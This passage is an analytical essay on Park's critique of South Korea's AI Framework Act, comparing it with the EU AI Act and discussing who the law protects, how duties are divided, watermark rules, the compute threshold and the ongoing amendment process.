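Welfare systems are even harder to classify. Software that decides who receives a benefit is allocative, and software that detects fraud is punitive. If a system flags a claimant as suspicious and the payments stop, it is both. Allocative systems need equal sensitivity and punitive systems need high precision. A system can meet one requirement and fail the other, so the outcome would depend largely on who chooses the label.

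Some risks exist before a model is given any task. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the danger begins when its developer releases the weights, and rules for deployment come too late. Park's exception for national security could cover this if it included tests before release. That reading would be sensible, but it would bring back much of the model-level regulation he wants to postpone.

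### The case for a horizontal law

The best argument for a horizontal law is that it protects people whom no sector regulator covers. South Korea's National Human Rights Commission made a version of this argument in July 2023, when it asked legislators to bring the country's AI bill closer to the EU's, with stronger remedies, human rights impact assessments and an independent regulator. Park accepts that horizontal rules avoid gaps, but he answers that legislators can write a targeted rule when a new harm appears. People would be unprotected until that rule took effect, and a harm that no regulator is responsible for may take longer to notice.

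Park's categories would close some of the gaps. The allocative rules would cover hiring, credit, insurance and admissions, so the 3C framework resembles five smaller horizontal laws more than a set of sector laws. But he doesn't say who would enforce the rules where there is no regulator, so a landlord's tenant-ranking software might go untested even though it would clearly be allocative.

Defenders can also reply that the EU Act is less uniform than Park suggests. CEPS pointed out that it covers particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for example, the high-risk rules in the original proposal applied only to systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. Renda and colleagues, whose study supported the Act, agreed with Park that AI's risks depend heavily on context and use. The two sides disagree mainly about whether high-risk uses need one common list of duties.

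### Europe's delay

The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that would tell developers how to comply were late. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reported about 35 planned standards and estimated that a firm could need six to twelve months to implement one. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties to no later than December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU governments gave final approval to the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, on 29 June 2026. The bans on certain practices and the duties for general-purpose models had applied since 2025.

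The delay supports Park's claim that broad duties are hard to follow until someone turns them into measurable tests. It also suggests a problem with his own 3C framework, which depends even more on technical standards and needs countries to agree on them. European bodies couldn't finish on time for one law with a fixed deadline, so a global set of measures for five categories would probably take much longer.

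Other critics of the Act have reached similar conclusions. Ebers (2024) objects to its closed risk categories and to the double burdens that a horizontal law creates. The CCIA, a technology industry association, has promoted a study by Ebers on the same theme, so industry has an interest in this criticism, though that doesn't make it wrong. Morgan Lewis' *EU Parliament Publishes Report on Interaction Between EU Digital Regulations* (2025) reports that a study for the European Parliament found that the high-risk lists create legal ambiguity. The policy brief *Simplifying European AI Regulation* recommends resolving overlaps in a more sector-specific way, but would keep the Act's protections for fundamental rights. Park goes further than these proposals, because he would replace the horizontal law.

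South Korea went ahead with its Act while Europe was still discussing the delay. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) describes the Act as the world's first horizontal AI regime to be fully implemented.

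## What does he think is wrong with South Korea's AI Framework Act?

Park's main complaint is that the Act, as the science ministry reads it, protects the companies that buy AI systems instead of the people those systems judge. In his 2026 article, he blames this partly on the Act's drafting and partly on the ministry's guidelines. He also objects to the duties the Act places on developers and distributors, its watermark rules and the way it identifies the most advanced models.

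### What the Act requires

Businesses that offer generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that a product or service uses it, and must mark generated output. For high-impact AI, they must also manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide for human oversight and keep records. They should also try to assess the effect on basic rights. The most advanced systems have separate safety duties, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. Unlike the EU's law, the Act bans no uses of AI. The ministry can order a business to correct or suspend a service, and the highest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000).

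High-impact AI covers ten listed fields, but a system in one of them doesn't automatically count. The ministry also considers how serious the effects are and how much a person is really involved. Lee Keun-woo, the lawyer who wrote the guide for companies, contrasts software that corrects typing errors in CVs with software that ranks applicants. Only the second is likely to count, and an employer can't avoid this by having a manager approve the ranking without reading it. A ruling from the ministry takes 30 days, or up to 60 with an extension, according to Tech Policy Press' *South Korea May Regret Being First With New AI Law*.

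The ministry has kept the high-impact category small. Under its guideline, for example, hiring systems qualify only if they fully automate hiring. In January 2026, the ministry said that few systems other than highly automated self-driving cars qualified. Its decree exempts some products, such as digital medical devices and self-driving cars, from all or part of the high-impact duties if they comply with their own sector's law.

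### A telecoms regulator's law

Park traces the Act's design to the ministry's history. One branch of the ministry began as a postal agency, took on telephone networks, and later stretched telecoms law to cover internet companies and online platforms. The government put that branch, rather than the one responsible for science policy, in charge of AI. Park attributes the choice of a horizontal law to "bureaucratic rent-seeking", arguing that the ministry wanted authority over AI in every industry while other agencies were competing for it.

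He also thinks the ministry put speed ahead of quality. In 2024, two successive science ministers publicly urged the National Assembly to pass the bill quickly. Park accepts that they may have had a more sympathetic motive, since the Korean public and press tend to blame the government when an accident happens and no law is in place. On 17 December 2024, the chair of the Assembly's judiciary committee acknowledged that parts of the bill might be unfinished and said a later amendment could fix them. The Assembly passed the bill nine days later.

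The other pressure came from civic groups, led by the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They wanted an EU-style law that banned some uses of AI. The ministry had wanted the law to include the principle "allow first, regulate later". The groups and the National Human Rights Commission opposed that principle. The first bill lapsed in 2024, and the next Assembly dropped the principle. In Park's account, the ministry combined promotion and regulation in one law so that each side would get something it wanted.

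Park was on the losing side of the argument, and this is his interpretation. His sources support his claims about the hurry and the civic pressure better than his claim about the ministry's motive. He himself reports that officials informally described the regulatory parts as something they had to accept to pass the promotional ones, which doesn't sound like an agency eager for regulatory power. Once the Act had passed, the ministry used its guidelines to leave out most businesses that use AI, giving up much of the authority it had supposedly wanted.

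### Who protects whom

Park uses a hiring system as an example of the problem. A builds the system, B resells it unchanged, company C uses it to recruit, and D applies for a job.

| | A (developer) | B (distributor) | C (deployer) | D (affected person) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Owes full duties | Owes light duties | Owes duties | Protected |
| Korean Act, as the ministry reads it | Owes full duties | Owes most of the same duties | Protected as a "user" | Not protected by the main duties |

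The Korean Act covers businesses that develop and provide AI, and businesses that use AI to provide products or services. Many readers took the second group to mean deployers such as C. The ministry was worried about burdening every industry, so it stressed the word "provide". If C makes cars and uses AI only to choose its staff, for example, it doesn't provide AI to anyone. The ministry therefore counts C as a user, which the Act defines as someone who receives an AI product or service. The Act requires businesses to inform and protect users, so those duties now benefit C.

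Oddly, A must tell C that the software uses AI, which C presumably knew when it bought it, but this rule doesn't require anyone to tell D. If the system fails, under the guideline A should try to compensate C, even though C could have settled the matter in its contract. Similarly, the Act protects hospitals and railway companies but not their patients and passengers. Park contrasts this with environmental law, which protects everyone a dangerous product might harm, not just its buyers. He suspects that the ministry was thinking of telecoms, where customers need protection because a carrier has power over them, whereas an AI developer seldom has such power over C.

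The ministry does take some account of D. The impact assessment covers people's basic rights in general, and the guideline recommends considering affected persons when the system evaluates someone other than the user. But the law requires only an effort to carry out the assessment, with no penalty for failing to, and Park finds no basis in the statute for the recommendation. The hiring example also holds only if C leaves the decision to the system. If a recruiter at C properly weighs the scores, the system may not count as high-impact, and A and B would then owe no one the high-impact duties.

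Courts don't have to follow the guideline, and Park thinks it misreads the Act. A business that provides services "by use of" someone else's AI sounds more like C than A or B. If a court agreed with him, C would have duties that the ministry had said belonged to others.

Lawyers are already advising clients based on the ministry's interpretation. In Moon's *"AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?"* (2026), a lawyer says that a games studio that draws its artwork with a commercial AI tool is probably just a user, but a studio that puts AI characters into its game has to label them.

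Others find the line less clear. Kim's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (2026) reports that at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a finance company that screens loan applicants with AI it built itself. The company could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so needn't tell applicants about the AI. Applicants who didn't know about it would struggle to challenge its result. Kang said the Act should rule out this reading. In late October, a business federation had requested 19 changes, reflecting the opposite worry that in-house AI faces the same regulation as services for customers (*Busan Ilbo*, *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, 2026).

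### Duties moved up the chain

After exempting C, the ministry gave C's duties to A and B. Its guideline divides the high-impact duties into 23 items, which Park lists. A counts as both kinds of business and is responsible for all 23, while B is responsible for 19. The items include monitoring the system in use, collecting feedback, carrying out regular inspections and training people. But C runs the system, and A may have no access to it or to the applicants. The EU Act makes C responsible for overseeing the system in use and requires A to design it so that C can oversee it.

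B is worse off, because it didn't build the system and may be unable to change it. Distributors are often startups, so a small company may have to protect a much larger customer. B should also try to assess the system's effect on basic rights before selling it, although B can only guess how each customer will use the system. Park calls these "imaginary assessments".

Some of the duties may be impossible to meet for open-weight models. The guideline calls for developers to inform and train the businesses that build on their models, but a developer who posts a model on Hugging Face usually doesn't know who has downloaded it. The safety card that Park and his colleagues proposed would at least attach the information to the model. The guidelines also don't settle whether a general-purpose model can be high-impact, or who is responsible after someone substantially changes a system or changes its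 purpose. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly, raised a similar problem at the November seminar. According to Kim, Jeong said that the Act doesn't deal adequately with how developers and operators share responsibility, or with compensation for victims.

### Visible watermarks

The Act contains two overlapping rules on generated content, which Park attributes to a drafting error. Under the ministry's solution, a logo or line of text on the screen is enough for content that stays inside a chatbot or image generator. If a user can download or share the content, it needs either a mark that people can see or hear, or a hidden one that software can read. A business that chooses the hidden mark must still give at least one visible or audible notice. Deepfakes always need a mark that people can perceive.

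Park objects that visible marks give users information they already have, and that anyone can crop them out. Hidden marks are harder to remove but have little effect unless platforms check for them. The Act also does not cover ordinary users, who make most deepfakes. Hong (2026) reports in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* that another lawyer at the November seminar also criticised the lack of any duty on the social media and streaming platforms where such content spreads.

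Park is right about the platforms, but his case against visible marks is weaker. Someone who receives a fake video didn't make it and may not know it is fake, so they are the kind of affected person Park wants the law to protect. A visible mark helps them if nobody has removed it. Park also concedes that hidden marks are still maturing.

Companies are confused about the Act. Of the 461 online queries the ministry's help desk had received by September 2026, 212 concerned the transparency duties (Cho, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

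### The computing threshold

The safety duties for advanced systems apply only if a system was trained using a total of at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, uses state-of-the-art technology, and poses a broad and serious risk to life, safety or basic rights. Its developer must then identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for accidents and report to the ministry. When Park was writing, no Korean model reached the computing threshold. He cites estimates of 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4.

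Park objects that a model's capability no longer depends only on its training. Reasoning models and agents can perform better by computing for longer while in use, so a model below the threshold might match one above it. The ministry couldn't apply the duties to such a model, however dangerous it was, because a system must meet all three conditions. Park doesn't propose a replacement for the threshold. A threshold based on computing during use would be awkward, because the amount varies with the user and the question.

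### From outside critic to Item 34

Park had opposed this kind of law since 2021, when the European Commission proposed its AI Act and the ministry's leadership asked experts for their views. He advised against copying the EU proposal, for much the same reasons he later gave in his 3C paper. In December 2023 he wrote an op-ed in the daily *JoongAng Ilbo* calling the EU model the wrong answer. He argued in a 2024 Korean paper that the Framework Act needed amending before it took effect, and in another in 2025 he asked who protects whom under the ministry's draft rules.

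None of this stopped the Act, but he had more success with the National AI Strategy Council. Park chaired a subcommittee of the Korean Association for AI and Law that drafted amendments. The association's members struggled to agree on a proposal, but he says his subcommittee's draft became the prototype for Item 34 of the Council's National AI Action Plan. He also credits Alice Oh, a computer scientist who chaired the Council's global cooperation committee, with a significant part in shaping it.

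Item 34 says that the Act's regulatory provisions and draft rules lack "clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". The Council had considered a delay but settled for repairing the Act after it took effect. It told the ministry to amend the Act so as to:

- protect affected persons instead of users;
- divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers;
- define how far a developer is responsible for what others do with its system;
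- improve the transparency rules.

It also ordered changes that need no new statute, such as excluding general-purpose models from the high-impact category.

Park is therefore partly assessing a reform he helped write. He acknowledges this, calls his method "autoethnography" (research that draws on the author's own experience), and says he isn't speaking for the Council. He also discloses that the science ministry funded the grants behind the article, which he presents as evidence of Korea's commitment to free speech. The funding doesn't seem to have softened his criticism. His involvement is a bigger concern, because the account of his influence on Item 34 comes from him.

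### His amendments

Park's own proposals are more specific than Item 34:

- Developers would take on the high-impact duties, according to the purpose they intend for a system. Developers and distributors of general-purpose models would be exempt.
- Duties that arise only in use, such as real-time human oversight, would disappear from the Act. Developers of safety-critical systems would still have to build in the means of oversight.
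- Deployers would carry out impact assessments, at first perhaps only in the public sector, where another law will require them from 28 February 2027.
- Deployers would tell affected persons when they use AI, but for a narrower range of systems.
- The ministry would set general principles for labelling, and sector agencies would adapt them to serious misuse such as sexual deepfakes. Visible watermarks would no longer be compulsory, and developers and platforms would work out hidden marks and detection between them.

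In the hiring example, C would have to tell D about the AI, A would be responsible for building the system properly, and B would have little to do. But C is a private company, so at first it might not have to assess the effect on applicants, and the Act wouldn't require it to have a person check the results. Park expects sector law to protect D. That is plausible for patients and rail passengers, because hospitals and railways already have safety rules. Whether D is protected depends on how well employment law deals with automated hiring, which his article doesn't examine. The Act would recognize D, but it might give D little more than the right to a notice.

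### The ministry, the Commission and the civic groups

In a January 2026 press release that Park quotes, the ministry said that the Act focuses on promoting industry and follows a principle of "minimum necessary regulation". It has also promised a grace period of at least a year, in which it will impose no fines and will investigate only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Lee Keun-woo warns companies that their duties under the Act still apply during this period. The ministry's reading of "user" is also meant to keep regulation light, and Park accepts that it reduced the burden on industry.

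The National Human Rights Commission and the civic groups think the law is too weak. The Commission objected in September 2025 to postponing it, and in December asked the ministry to improve the decree's protection of human dignity and other rights. The civic groups still want bans on some uses of AI, and in January 2026 they said the Act ignores citizens' safety and human rights.

They seem to agree with Park about whom the law should protect. In the title of their September 2025 statement, the groups demand protection for "Citizens Affected by the Risks of AI", and the human rights impact assessments that the Commission requested in 2023 would also cover people other than paying customers. Both sides could probably support an amendment that replaced "user" with "affected person". They would still disagree about what C owes D beyond a notice, since the groups want an EU-style law and Park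 wants to leave most of this to sector rules.

Independent assessments are split along similar lines. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) wants the ministry to define high-impact AI one use at a time, with the ministries for each sector, and to align the Act with existing law. Her best example is Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones. The Act would require only a watermark on such an image, while the sexual violence law provides for up to five years in prison for making one to distribute. This supports Park's case for sector law. But she also wants higher penalties, phased in over time, because a fine of $20,000, compared with the EU's maximum of €35 million, matters little to a large company.

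ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) is closer to Park's view. It praises the Act's national strategy but criticises its broad definitions, labelling rules and computing threshold, and recommends judging companies by results instead of paperwork. The paperwork is a problem for small firms. In a survey of 101 Korean AI startups reported by Tech Policy Press, 98 per cent had no system for complying with the Act.

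### Where the amendment stands

The ministry set up a study group of 50 people in late March 2026, with sections for academics, industry and civil society. In September a working group began turning the study group's ideas into clauses, and the ministry planned to pursue the reform in the last quarter of the year. *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026) reports that the group may draft alternative versions of a clause where members disagree sharply. No government bill appears to have followed by mid-November, when Kang was still asking for a clearer definition of who the Act covers.

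The amendments made so far deal with other matters. Under the amendments that took effect in July, public bodies should consider AI products first, and people who have difficulty using AI should get support, according to *Edaily*'s *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). Another amendment, passed in October, is about sharing training data built through government projects, according to *Newspim*'s *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026).

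Lawmakers have also proposed changes. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills proposed between 22 June and 3 August. One would have developers add hidden marks and service operators add visible ones. This separates their roles, as Park wants, but keeps the visible mark he would drop. Another would extend the high-impact category beyond hiring to systems that assign work and manage staff.

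On 6 November the Strategy Council adopted principles for all new AI legislation. Ministries should amend the Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones, and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them (Kim 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). This helps the parts of Item 34 that only clarify the law, but it may make it harder to give C a new duty to inform D.

The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027. Unless the Assembly amends the Act by then or the ministry extends the period, the ministry could start routine investigations and fines under rules that still treat C as the party to protect.
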